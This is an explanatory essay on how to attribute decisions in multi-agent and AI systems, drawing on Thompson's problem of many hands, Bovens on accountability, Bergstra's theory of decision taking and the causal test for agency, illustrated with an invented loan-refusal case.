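# Who took the decision? Attributing decisions in multi-agent and AI systems

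## Who took the decision? The question and a worked example

Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agent that produced it and, where possible, to the step at which the agent did so. This is simple when one person makes a choice and carries it out, but harder when committees, departments, contractors and computer programs each contribute to the outcome. Political scientists and lawyers have studied this problem in governments and companies for decades. Engineers now face it too, because organisations have begun to run systems in which several AI programs pass work to one another and to human staff.

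People who ask "who took the decision?" are usually asking three things: which event was the decision, which agent took it, and who must answer for it by explaining it, putting it right or bearing a penalty. The agent who took the decision may not be the one who must answer for it. Suppose a committee votes for a new rule, an official drafts the order and a minister signs it unread. One could date the decision to the vote or to the signature, but Parliament will summon the minister in either case.

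Decision making is the whole process, including preparation, while decision taking is only the final act that produces the decision. The decision taker is the agent, person or group whose act it is. The official who drafted the order helped make the decision. Whether the committee or the minister took it depends on whose act produced it, and everyday speech has no settled rule for that.

### Agents, principals and traces

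In the broad sense, an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a committee, a company or a program. Writers on AI often mean something narrower. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model (a program that generates text) together with software that lets it work in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system has two or more agents connected so that the behaviour of one can depend on another, whether through messages or only through a file that both can edit.

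A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, such as a clerk's employer or the firm that runs a chatbot. A delegation chain is the route from a principal through agents and tools to the final action. A protocol is a set of agreed steps, either for preparing and taking a certain kind of decision, such as a bank's lending procedure, or for exchanging messages, such as the message format that two programs share. A thread is one sequence of steps that an agent carries out, often alongside others, so a clerk with forty files open is running forty threads. A trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, messages and actions in one run of a system.

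### An invented loan refusal

The following case is invented. Someone applies to a lender for a loan, and the application passes through four hands.

| Step | Who or what acts | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieval agent | The application | The application, with the credit record of another person of the same name |
| 2 | Scoring model, run by an outside bureau | The namesake's record | A score of 430 |
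| 3 | Orchestrating agent, which coordinates the other programs | The score, and the cut-off of 600 that the lender's board has set | A draft refusal |
| 4 | Clerk, who may release or reverse any draft | The draft refusal | The released refusal |

The right record would have given a score of 710, which clears the cut-off by 110 points.

After the first step, every program did what its designers intended. The score of 430 is correct for the record the model received, and it is below 600. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes the same pattern in fraud detection, in which out-of-date or incomplete data arrive in the expected format, pass the format checks and produce a wrong result that looks like a right one in the archive. In one illustration, a transaction that should get a risk score of 0.85 gets 0.62 and falls below the review threshold. A refused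 applicant can complain, but Solozobov points out that where people have no accessible way to appeal, wrongful findings against them go as unnoticed as missed frauds.

Several events could count as "the decision" in this case: the attachment of the record, the return of the score, the comparison with 600, the clerk's release, or the board's adoption of the cut-off before the application arrived. The possible decision takers include the four participants that handled the application, the board, and the lender as a whole. Those who might have to answer for the decision also include the bureau and whoever configured the retrieval agent.

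### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this kind of difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands". Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible", a sentence that *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) repeats. One common response, the hierarchical one, blames whoever is at the top, and another, the collective one, blames everybody. Thompson thinks that both distort what responsibility means, and prefers to judge each person by whether their conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

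The criteria need adjusting before they fit an organisation. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is frequently true in an office, where one official can often stand in for another. But as Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility*, if it excuses one official, it excuses them all. The solution is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Even then, the harm from an oil spill or a banking crisis can exceed the sum of the blame that individuals deserve. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint named overseers for the design of their procedures, so that next time a specific person will have been responsible for fixing the defect.

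Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, dispute that the difficulty is one of principle. They argue that such conclusions are "too quick" and come mainly from the method of analysis. Later formal work, such as *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), distinguishes outcomes for which no single agent is responsible (a responsibility gap) from those for which two or more are (diffusion).

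A court or a parliament has the more practical problem of deciding whom to summon. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), lists four strategies. A corporate strategy would call the lender to account for the loan refusal, and a hierarchical one would call its chief executive. Under a collective strategy, any employee could be called to account, which is quick but, in most organisations, plainly unfair. An individual strategy holds each person to account in proportion to their contribution. Bovens finds this the most morally adequate of the four, but it also depends most on establishing who did what.

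AI agents may make that account harder to give. Solozobov uses the term "decision diffusion" for systems in which an orchestrating agent splits a goal into sub-tasks and delegates them to other agents, which may delegate again. The decision is then a branching graph of smaller decisions, with no single point that a log entry could record. In a human hierarchy, the chain of command fixes who bears ultimate responsibility, and Solozobov sees no equivalent among the agents. The argument rests on the structure of such systems, not on measurements, and it concerns those whose agents act most freely. The loan refusal, with four steps in a fixed order, is much simpler, but the three questions are difficult even there.

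### Causing, authorising and answering

Much of the trouble comes from the word "responsible". In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain who lost his ship to separate four senses of the word, which Johnson explains in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the passengers' safety because of his post (role responsibility). He insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the wreck (causal responsibility, the only sense that can apply to storms). Doctors judged him responsible for his actions because he was sane (capacity responsibility), and the courts held him responsible for the loss (liability responsibility).

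The standard test for whether an act or omission caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Many causes usually pass this test, and to name one of them "the cause" we must also judge what people were entitled to expect. In Thompson's example, an oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, that failure may still be among the most important causes.

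Having authority over a decision is different from causing its outcome. The lender's board had the authority to set a cut-off, and the clerk had the authority to release a letter, whatever either of them contributed to the error. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents between causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, and principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation that authorised the agent to act. An investigator may know which program attached the wrong record but not on whose authority it was running, because several teams shared one login or nobody logged which user it was serving. Reid and colleagues regard these as gaps in record-keeping that existing technology can close.

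Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By that definition, a lender that published the full trace of the refusal would be transparent but not yet accountable, since no one in particular would be entitled to question the lender or judge its conduct. Accountability is narrower than control, which also includes the orders and incentives that steer conduct beforehand.

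Causing harm and being answerable for it do not always coincide. Someone who unknowingly presses a button that sets off a bomb has caused the damage but is not to blame for it. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that the two should generally coincide, because penalizing people who contributed nothing gives nobody a reason to act better. Statutes also define "decision" in their own ways, which complicates the question.

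### Two poor answers

The loan applicant is likely to be told that "the system decided", which is accurate enough but nearly useless. Bad name-matching, a badly chosen cut-off and a clerk with no time to look need different repairs, and the answer doesn't distinguish between them. Thompson found the same evasion in the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which lists among the management failures that "information was not shared" and "analysis was not pooled". Those sentences don't identify which office failed to share or pool, which anyone trying to reform the agencies would need to know. The commission had chosen not to assign individual blame; one of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart".

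Thompson accepts fining or suing an organisation but objects to stopping there, because then either every member is equally to blame or every member is excused. Sometimes, though, "all of them together" is the best answer available. Reid and colleagues describe harms that emerge from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step, and they attribute such harms to the participating agents as a set. An investigator must look for a decisive step and fail to find one before giving that answer, because a log that is incomplete or hard to read can also make it seem that there was none.

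The rule "the last one to act decided" identifies the clerk in the loan example, but for the wrong reason. The clerk is easy to find and had the power to reverse the draft, yet the rule picks the clerk for acting last. Suppose the lender adds a program that e-mails each letter after the clerk releases it. The program now acts last, but nobody would conclude that it makes the lending decisions. If the clerk's power to release or reverse the draft matters, and it may matter a great deal, it matters whether or not the clerk acts last.

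The rule is also biased toward holding the nearest human responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studies well-known accidents with automated systems, and the press coverage of them, and describes how people can be blamed when they had limited control over what the machine did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone, as Elish puts it, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Reviewers can easily end up in that position because, according to Reid and colleagues, people come to over-trust automated output, and repeated requests for approval wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. The trace may not show how carefully a reviewer checked, since a click on "release" can leave the same entry whether the clerk compared dates of birth or only glanced at the layout of the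 letter. Reid and colleagues recommend testing reviewers by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

The clerk may still be to blame. On Thompson's account, ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so an official who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were likely is not excused when one occurs. It therefore matters how likely mix-ups between namesakes were and whether anyone had told the clerk, but the rule about the last to act can be applied without knowing either.

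### What kinds of evidence there are

Definitions and proofs can settle what follows from a stated meaning of "decision" or "responsible". Unlike a case study, a proof about a type of procedure holds for every procedure of that type, but it is no use to a reader who rejects its starting definition. Experiments can test a method against a known right answer, which real cases rarely provide. For example, researchers can plant an error in a team of AI agents and see whether a tracing method finds it. Other experiments ask people whom they hold responsible, which gives evidence about how people judge, though they may judge badly.

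Records of deployed systems show what ran and in what order, but Solozobov notes that a trace faithfully records what the system received, whether or not it was correct. The lender's log would show an attached record and a score of 430. Only an independent source, such as the applicant's date of birth, would reveal that the record belonged to a namesake. Accident inquiries can look beyond the log by interviewing staff and examining how managers had arranged the work, although their members may prefer to name no one, as the 2004 commission did. Courts do name someone, and their rulings are binding, but they apply the law of one jurisdiction and rule on the claims the parties chose to bring. A court could therefore order the lender to compensate the applicant without deciding which of the four hands took the decision.

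## Defining a decision so that its taker can be named

We need to settle what a decision is before we can work out which of the four hands took it. Jan Bergstra complains in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) that most writers on decision making take the meaning of the word for granted. Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, came to the problem from research on software outsourcing, and developed a definition in several papers up to 2014 under the name "outcome-oriented decision taking". The definition is long and strict. Many events that people call decisions don't meet it, and under the definition nobody took a decision in those cases.

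### The act and the document it produces

The word "decision" can mean an act ("the decision took the board two hours") or its result ("the decision is in the file"). Bergstra uses it only for the act, which an agent performs at a certain time and place. The act produces a decision outcome, a stored piece of information, such as a signed order, that remains afterwards. Effects follow only if people act on the outcome. When someone signs a contract to buy a second-hand car, the signing is the decision, the contract is the outcome, and the change of ownership is the effect.

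Defining a decision as an act is a sensible starting point for attribution, because an act has an agent, whereas a dozen people may have worked on a document. It also lets Bergstra divide decision making into preparation, which is working out what the outcome should contain, and taking, in which an agent promotes a proposed outcome to an actual one. Bergstra thinks that middle managers can sometimes have more influence through preparation, by proposing ideas for their superiors to decide on, than by taking the decisions that fall to them.

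People can also ask for a decision, wait for it, influence its outcome, or trigger it, which means causing someone to decide without affecting what they decide. The loan applicant asked for the decision and waited for it, while the retrieval agent had a bad influence on the outcome.

### What the definition requires

Bergstra defines a decision the way computer scientists often define things, by listing its components and giving the type of each. The table shows the main components, using the lender's board as an example. The details of the board's meeting are invented, like the rest of the case.

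| Item | What it records | The board's adoption of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | When and where the act happened, possibly over an interval | A meeting in March |
| Timing | What fixed the moment, such as a deadline | The yearly policy review |
| Decider | The agent or group that acted | The board |
| Role | The position that gives the act its weight | Governing body of the lender |
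| Inputs | Options, advice, test reports and earlier proposals | Figures on past defaults |
| Outcome | A lasting text or code, with its type and how new its content is | A minuted rule to refuse scores below 600 |
| Protocol | The required preparatory steps | A risk report, then a discussion |
| Scopes | The groups of agents concerned | The lending staff, future applicants and others |
| Expectation | What the decider thinks will follow | Fewer defaults |
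| Intention | What the decider wants to achieve | Smaller losses |

A risk analysis is optional, and expectations and intentions may have a private version that differs from the public one.

A decision has five scopes. The endorsement scope contains the decider and anyone on whose behalf the decider acts. The primary announcement scope contains the addressees, and the implementation scope contains those who will put the outcome into effect. The secondary announcement scope contains other agents who may hear of the decision, and it can be empty if the decision is secret. The effect scope contains everyone the outcome is supposed to affect. Future applicants are in the effect scope of the board's rule even if nobody tells them the cut-off.

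Bergstra calls the members of the endorsement scope "co-deciders". Oddly, this makes the lender a co-decider in every letter a clerk writes on its behalf. Anyone who wants to distinguish an agent from its principal has to look at the "decider" item and ignore the "co-decider" label. Committee decisions are easier to attribute, since Bergstra holds that when a group takes a decision, each member takes it.

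People act on the outcome because of the decider's role. If a visitor wrote "refuse below 600" on a whiteboard at the lender's office, the staff would have no reason to follow it, even if the text were identical to the board's rule. The decider must also intend the outcome to achieve something and have grounds for expecting that it will. The decider need not have weighed several options, because the only alternative may have been not to decide yet. But the decider must have been undecided for some time, however short, so a spontaneous act does not qualify.

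Bergstra also refuses to infer a decision just because something happened. After an emergency evacuation, an observer may speak of "the evacuation decision" when people simply left. In a much graver example, several serious human rights violations of the twentieth century seem not to have followed from any well-organised decision process. An investigator who looks for the decision taker in such a case may be trying to attribute a decision that nobody took. Even without a decision in this sense, an act can have enormous consequences and its agent can have a great deal to answer for.

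### Choices, votes and split-second actions

Some events would meet these requirements but still not seem like decisions to Bergstra, so the definition excludes picking from a predetermined menu, voting, and "action determination", which means working out what to do and doing it at once. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (Bergstra, 2012) gives the example of a driver who sees a traffic light turn red and must stop abruptly, stop gently or drive on. The driver acts without first producing a document or other stored outcome.

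The exclusion of menu choices is harder to accept. In Bergstra's example, a committee that picks one of several candidates for a job makes a choice, and the higher body it advises then decides on the appointment. But the definition's permitted types of outcome include a "reply", a yes or no to a question put in advance, and its permitted degrees of novelty include an "indication", in which the decider marks one answer on a given list. Bergstra also gives granting or refusing permission on request as an example of a decision. These all look like selections from a menu. In *Decision Taking as a Service* (2012), Bergstra concedes that decisions and choices overlap but maintains that most decisions are not choices.

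The best fix is probably to follow the appointment example and treat picking an option as preparation. The decision is then the later act by which someone in the right role gives that option its force. This fits another requirement in *Decision Taking as a Service*, that an outcome must largely explain itself, so a bare "yes" counts only if it refers clearly to the question. However, any menu choice can then become a decision once a person with authority signs a statement of it, so the exclusion of menu choices rules out much less than it first appeared to. This helps attribution, since a strict reading would leave most official rulings on applications without a decision taker.

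Some votes also come closer to being decisions than others. An anonymous voter in a national election can't predict what difference one ballot will make, and Bergstra doubts that millions of voters share an intention. A small board that votes openly may take a decision, provided that its members act in their roles and understand what effects the result will have, and that publishing the result is what brings those effects about. The next section discusses whether groups can have intentions at all.

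### The Hedwige polder

The longest real case in these papers is a dispute over the Hertogin Hedwige polder, farmland behind dykes on the Western Scheldt, the estuary that leads to the port of Antwerp. Belgium wanted the waterway improved for larger ships, which would cause some ecological damage, and one proposed compensation was to let the tide back into the polder. Farmers and landowners objected strongly. By 2012 the matter had gone on for about twenty years.

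Bergstra describes one package from the Dutch parliament. The government was to improve the waterway, prepare to flood the polder, and meanwhile look for alternatives, preferring one if it was attractive enough. A later government proposal would have kept two thirds of the polder dry, at an extra cost of some 150 million euros for about 200 hectares. Bergstra's account ends in May 2012, when parliament rejected this proposal and left the question until after the next elections.

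Bergstra classifies such results as social choice, a procedure that combines many votes into one result. In a group as large as a parliament, a package amended by members with different aims may not express anyone's intention. The polder could therefore be flooded without anyone having decided to flood it. Bergstra would have preferred ministers to take decisions that matched their own intentions and then ask parliament to ratify them. An investigator could then name someone, because Bergstra holds that the taker keeps primary responsibility after ratification.

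Bergstra was not a neutral observer. The paper discloses a preference for flooding the whole polder and ownership of farmland about seven kilometres away. The classification is also open to dispute. Parliament had undoubted authority, and its package was a lasting text that set out what the government should do next and had most of the items in the table. The lack of a shared intention does not obviously disqualify the package altogether, and Bergstra's own theory allows a less drastic answer.

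### Degrees of decision and earlier causes

That answer is "decisionness", the degree to which an event qualifies as a decision. Bergstra suggests a value of 1 for an event with all the attributes and 0 for one with only an outcome. There is no formula for the values in between, and stakeholders may rate the same event differently. Calling an utterance a decision does not by itself raise its decisionness. One could place parliament's package somewhere in the middle of the scale and list the missing attributes, which is more informative than just saying that it was not a decision.

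Bergstra also considers the minister or priest who declares a couple married. Under the definition, the declaration counts as a decision, and the celebrant could have declined to make it for a variety of reasons. People are reluctant to call it a decision because the couple made up their minds long ago, the certificate is ready, and the celebrant seems to have no choice. The example matters for every official who mostly approves what others have prepared.

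Sometimes the approval really is a formality, because one agent's preparatory decision has created a situation from which another agent's decision must follow. Bergstra calls the earlier decision an original cause of the effects and adds that its taker may be morally responsible, even though others may still hold the later taker responsible. In *Decision Taking for Selling Thread Startup*, Bergstra (2012) explains how this can happen in stages. A plan for reaching a decision usually has several points at which the participants can still stop. Once they pass the last one, the decision is unavoidable, although nobody has taken it yet. The agent who made the decision inevitable is then not the one who took it, and a definition of decision taking identifies only the agent who took it.

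One objection is that the definition is stipulated. Bergstra built it independently of any empirical observation and asks readers to set their earlier intuitions aside. Such a definition can't be false but can be unhelpful, which Bergstra openly worries about. Research on mathematics teaching had suggested that people who move flexibly between inconsistent meanings of a concept perform better than those who insist on one refined meaning. If the same is true of decisions, learning the theory could make someone worse at taking them. Bergstra thinks it important to find out before advertising the theory as a practical tool. The danger is smaller for attribution, because an investigator needs consistent terms more than a manager does.

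### Threads and protocols

An organisation can set a protocol, or list of instructions, for each class of decision. Bergstra treats a decision process as a thread that someone produces by carrying out those instructions. Some steps are part of taking the decision itself. For example, just before the transfer of a house, the parties check the insurance, the keys, the meter readings and everyone's identification.

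The sale of a house also shows how two agents can share a thread. In Bergstra's model, a broker runs the selling thread and calls on the owner at important points, such as starting the sale, accepting a bid or changing the terms. The broker does most of the work in between without asking. The broker therefore drives the process, but the owner takes the decisions. The arrangement is much the same when an orchestrating program sends drafts to a clerk. If the owner merely says "yes" to a bid, and local custom makes that binding, Bergstra counts the reply as action determination. The house is sold, but the owner has not taken a decision to accept, as they would have by signing a contract.

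A decision taker usually has several threads open. In *Personal Multi-threading*, Bergstra (2014) uses "strategic interleaving" for switching between them according to a policy instead of at random. Threads with unrelated content can still affect one another. In Bergstra's example, a politician loses support over the handling of one case and can then no longer act effectively on others. Similarly, a clerk who is suspended over one file leaves thirty-nine others undecided, for a reason not recorded in those files.

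Bergstra also warns against imposing threads on past events. A thread has branches for what might happen, whereas a trace records what did happen. Someone who has won a lottery three times may group the wins under "good luck", though no plan or cause connects them. Observers may divide the same history differently, so even an investigator with a complete log has to show that the steps they grouped together belonged to one process at the time.

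### Handing decisions to a service provider

Bergstra asks whether an organisation can buy decision taking as a service. The answer depends on whether the task is outsourced or outtasked. Outsourcing moves a task to another organisation together with the people or other resources that perform it, while outtasking moves only the task, and only temporarily. Preparation for a decision can be outsourced or outtasked, and consultants do much of it. Decision taking itself can only be outtasked, because managers who moved to another organisation would no longer be the management of the first, and an organisation that gave up its decisions indefinitely would no longer be independent.

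Juries that award prizes, private bankers who trade for their clients and mountain guides all take decisions for others within limits. The client and provider must agree in advance which types of decision the arrangement covers. The client's management must then accept the provider's decisions as if they were its own, and can't undo them any more easily than its own. The governing body keeps ultimate responsibility and the power to end the arrangement, and must be able to argue that handing over the decisions serves the organisation's interests. The provider shares responsibility for what it decides. A consultant who only suggests outcomes has not taken a decision, even if the client follows the advice closely.

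Intentions are difficult to account for because a provider acts for someone else's purposes. Bergstra leaves open whether one agent can really delegate an intention to another, but allows the provider to "pretend" intentions on the client's behalf if it does so consistently and in the client's interest. This is quite a large concession in a theory that makes intention a condition of deciding. It may be unavoidable, because employees and lawyers also pursue aims that are not their own.

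In the loan example, the bureau did part of the preparation but had no authority to refuse anyone a loan, so the lender had not delegated any decision to it.

### How a decision differs from a promise

Decisions and promises both announce what should happen. Bergstra and Burgess (2008) argue in *A static Theory of Promises* that promises are a simpler concept than obligations and do more to reduce uncertainty about how a group of agents will behave. In *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing*, Bergstra (2013) develops a version in which a promise makes an intention known to others, who adjust their own plans. A promise needs no document or official role. The promised act results from the promiser's intention, not from the announcement of it. A decision outcome leads other people to act because the taker has authority over them, even if doing so is not in their interest. People outside the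 taker's jurisdiction may treat the same outcome as if it were only a promise.

The boundary between deciding and promising is not always clear. One passage in *Decision Taking as a Service* makes them separate classes of action, while another calls deciding a subcategory of promising. Bergstra later describes "promissory decisions", which only the taker has to carry out. Such a decision can bind its taker, whereas Bergstra holds that a promise alone creates no obligation.

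For Bergstra, the decision process is over once the outcome exists and is available. Mouritsen and Kreiner, in *Accounting, Decisions and Promises*, agree that a decision ends a process, but they also see it as the start of a promise about an uncertain future, which managers must keep adjusting and investing in. An investigator who stopped at the outcome would learn who adopted a cut-off of 600 but not who should have reviewed it when conditions changed.

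### Do AI agents take decisions?

In 2012 Bergstra argued that software agents "choose without deciding", for two reasons. First, a decision taker has to maintain explicit intentions and expectations, in a setting where agents consult a stock of recorded outcomes before acting. Designers could build software this way, but intelligent behaviour doesn't require it. Second, a decision taker needs a role that gives its outcomes weight with others, and Bergstra found it hard to imagine an artificial agent with such authority unless it impersonated a human.

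Bergstra accepted that machines could take decisions, calling this an advanced feature for artificial agents, "though not an inaccessible feature". Under the 2011 definition, decisions too fast for people would already need a machine as the decision maker. The 2013 paper went a little further by introducing "internalised" decisions, whose outcome stays in the taker's mind until something triggers it, and allowing that the taker might be an artificial agent.

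The first of the two reasons is now much weaker. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as generating a course of action, whereas older programs executed a fixed policy. Suppose such an agent writes a plan to a shared file, with a goal and an expected result, and other agents read the file and carry out their parts. The plan is a lasting outcome, with a stated intention and an audience that acts on it. This is very close to the setting that Bergstra thought unnecessary for software. The stated goal may not be what actually drives the agent, but the same doubt applies to the goals recorded in a committee's minutes.

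Much of what AI researchers call deciding would still not meet the definition. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) catalogues the actions that papers on AI agents describe, and its entries under "deciding" include selecting the action with the highest score, taking a majority vote among evaluators, and starting a parallel line of work at a point of high uncertainty. Bergstra would call these choosing, voting and action determination, respectively. Another entry, declining a query outside the agent's role, comes closer, because an agent that leaves a reasoned refusal has done something like refusing permission.

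Authority was the stronger reason in 2012, but whether an agent has it now depends on what the deploying organisation has arranged. A company can allow an agent to approve refunds up to a fixed sum and instruct its payment system to act on the approvals. A later section describes signed records of this kind of delegation. Other programs and staff then follow the agent's outcomes because of its position, without it impersonating a human. Bergstra's account of outtasking includes a suitable role for the agent, that of an external taker with a defined set of topics and a mandate that the client can withdraw. The agent's borrowed goals would count as "pretended" intentions. The arrangement still lacks the provider's share of the responsibility, because permission to issue refunds doesn't make a program answerable for them.

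An AI agent with a defined role, whose recorded outcomes others act on, can therefore take decisions in Bergstra's sense, or at least rank high on the scale of decisionness. An agent that only picks its own next step does not take decisions in this sense. The definition can't settle whether a program is the right kind of thing to be a decider. Bergstra admits that only an agent with the power to take decisions can be a decider, which makes the concept circular. The definition also doesn't restrict who or what that agent can be.

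### The clerk and the board

In the loan example, the orchestrating agent produced a draft, and the clerk turned it into a letter with force by releasing it. The release promoted a proposed outcome to an actual one. The letter is a lasting document that refuses a request and contains its own explanation, and the clerk's role gave it its effect. The clerk could also have reversed the draft, just as the celebrant could have declined to marry the couple. The release was therefore a decision, and the clerk took it, with the lender as "co-decider".

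There are two reasons to hesitate. First, the clerk had only two options, release or reverse, so a strict reading of the exclusion would make the clerk's act a mere choice. The repaired reading avoids this because the release also put the refusal into effect. Second, the answer depends on the clerk's state of mind. A clerk who checked the file and expected the refusal to be sound meets the conditions on intention and expectation. A clerk who clicked by reflex hardly had an expectation about this applicant, so the release has a lower degree of decisionness.

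None of the programs took the decision. The retrieval agent and the scoring model helped prepare it. The orchestrating agent compared 430 with 600 under a fixed rule. Bergstra says when a taker has a procedure run automatically, outside their immediate control, one may prefer to call this an implicit decision or "no decision at all".

The board's adoption of the cut-off meets the definition more fully than the release does, assuming the board discussed it and voted openly. But the board decided on a rule for all applications and never considered this one. Its decision would be the "original cause" of the refusal only if it had made the refusal unavoidable, and the clerk could have reversed the refusal. The rule was not at fault either, since the applicant's true score of 710 would have passed. There were therefore two decisions with two takers, and neither taker made the mistake that mattered,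 which was attaching a namesake's record.

If the lender removed the clerk and sent the letters automatically, the board's adoption of the cut-off would be the only clear decision left. Nobody would have decided on the individual application unless the lender gave the orchestrating agent a role of its own. Bergstra remarks that turning decisions into mere choices can help an organisation that wants less accountability, traceability or transparency. A lender that automated the letters simply to save the clerk's time could produce the same result by accident.

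## Which components, and which groups, count as agents

Bergstra's definition attributes each decision to an agent or group that has the power to decide, but it does not help determine whether a scoring model or a lender is an agent. Researchers in causal modelling have developed a test for agency, mainly with machines in mind, and philosophers have worked out conditions under which a group counts as an agent. Both the test and the conditions become harder to apply when one AI model runs as many copies.

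### A causal test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent in this sense, because it would set a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also has a useful effect, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

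The rock shows why watching a system's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. A rival definition counts a system as an agent if mentioning an objective lets us describe its behaviour more briefly. Kenton and colleagues object that the rock might meet this definition by accident. A system that makes a single yes-or-no choice would fail to meet it even if it were an agent, because mentioning an objective couldn't make the description of its behaviour any shorter.

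Their experiment starts from a causal model, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which (a later section explains these models in full). They pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable responds to its causes.

In the paper's smallest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the probability of slipping, and the probabilities of where the cheese is.

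With these numbers, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that goes left gets it 30% of the time, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right. If the experimenters reverse the odds on the cheese, going left works 70% of the time, and the mouse switches once it learns this. It also switches if the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. These switches show that its decision rule depends on what its actions lead to.

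The mouse has to be able to learn of the change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it in the grid repeatedly. Intervening on a mechanism variable means changing the odds in every round, which gives the mouse time to adapt. Intervening on an ordinary variable means interfering with one round after the mouse has finished learning, for example by picking it up and putting it down on the left.

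The algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which mechanisms respond. It must then identify the decisions and the utilities, which are the things an agent wants for their own sake. It does this by cutting links:

- Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese. The mouse stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means.
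- Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut, and the mouse still responds to changes in the odds on it. The algorithm labels it a utility.
- Suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects where it lands. The mouse stops responding to the odds on the cheese as well. It had been responding because of what its choice would bring about, so the algorithm labels the choice a decision.

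The algorithm then assigns decisions and utilities that are linked in this way to the same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct model under five assumptions. The first two are that agents choose the best option in every situation, including those the experimenters create, and that they break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch arbitrarily. The third is that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in the way just described. The fourth is that the experimenters can set any mechanism to any deterministic rule, and the fifth is that each agent has its own utilities, which its decisions can affect. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds decisions but may also report some that aren't there.

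Hardly any organisation meets these assumptions in full, since clerks don't always choose the best option and nobody can change how a bank works at will. For teams, the most troublesome assumption is that agents have separate utilities. When Kenton and colleagues model a person and a robot assistant with the same utility, the algorithm assigns all of their decisions to one agent. It would do the same for a team of AI programs with a common goal. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves.

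### Frozen programs and the people who make them

A thermostat is a borderline case. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error and are then frozen, because only the training process adapts. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An investigator who traces an error to a frozen component should therefore look at whoever trained it.

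Agents built on language models are different, because they can read about a change and respond without retraining. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes agents that work around a missing software tool and move their work to the cloud when local hardware is slow. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the causal test and also requires a system to have a model of how its actions relate to outcomes. A language-model agent plausibly has such a model, at least for familiar tasks.

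### The choice of variables

The result of the test depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and the correctness of its readings. If the model includes all three, the test classifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the test classifies the thermometer as the decision. This second result is reasonable, since somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make, but a careless reader might conclude that the thermometer made a decision.

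Even the number of agents can depend on how detailed the model of a system is. In a common design for learning systems, a component called the actor picks actions, and another called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor aims for actions the critic rates highly and the critic aims for accurate predictions. A coarser model contains one agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate. They reject a third model that doesn't count the actor as an agent, because it would lead a safety analyst to conclude, wrongly, that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

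In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires a prior commitment, and that the choice of commitment is arbitrary. The boundary is unclear in the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person who acts. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have that as its goal. For the source of actions, they rely directly on the causal test, whose result depends on the choice of variables. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

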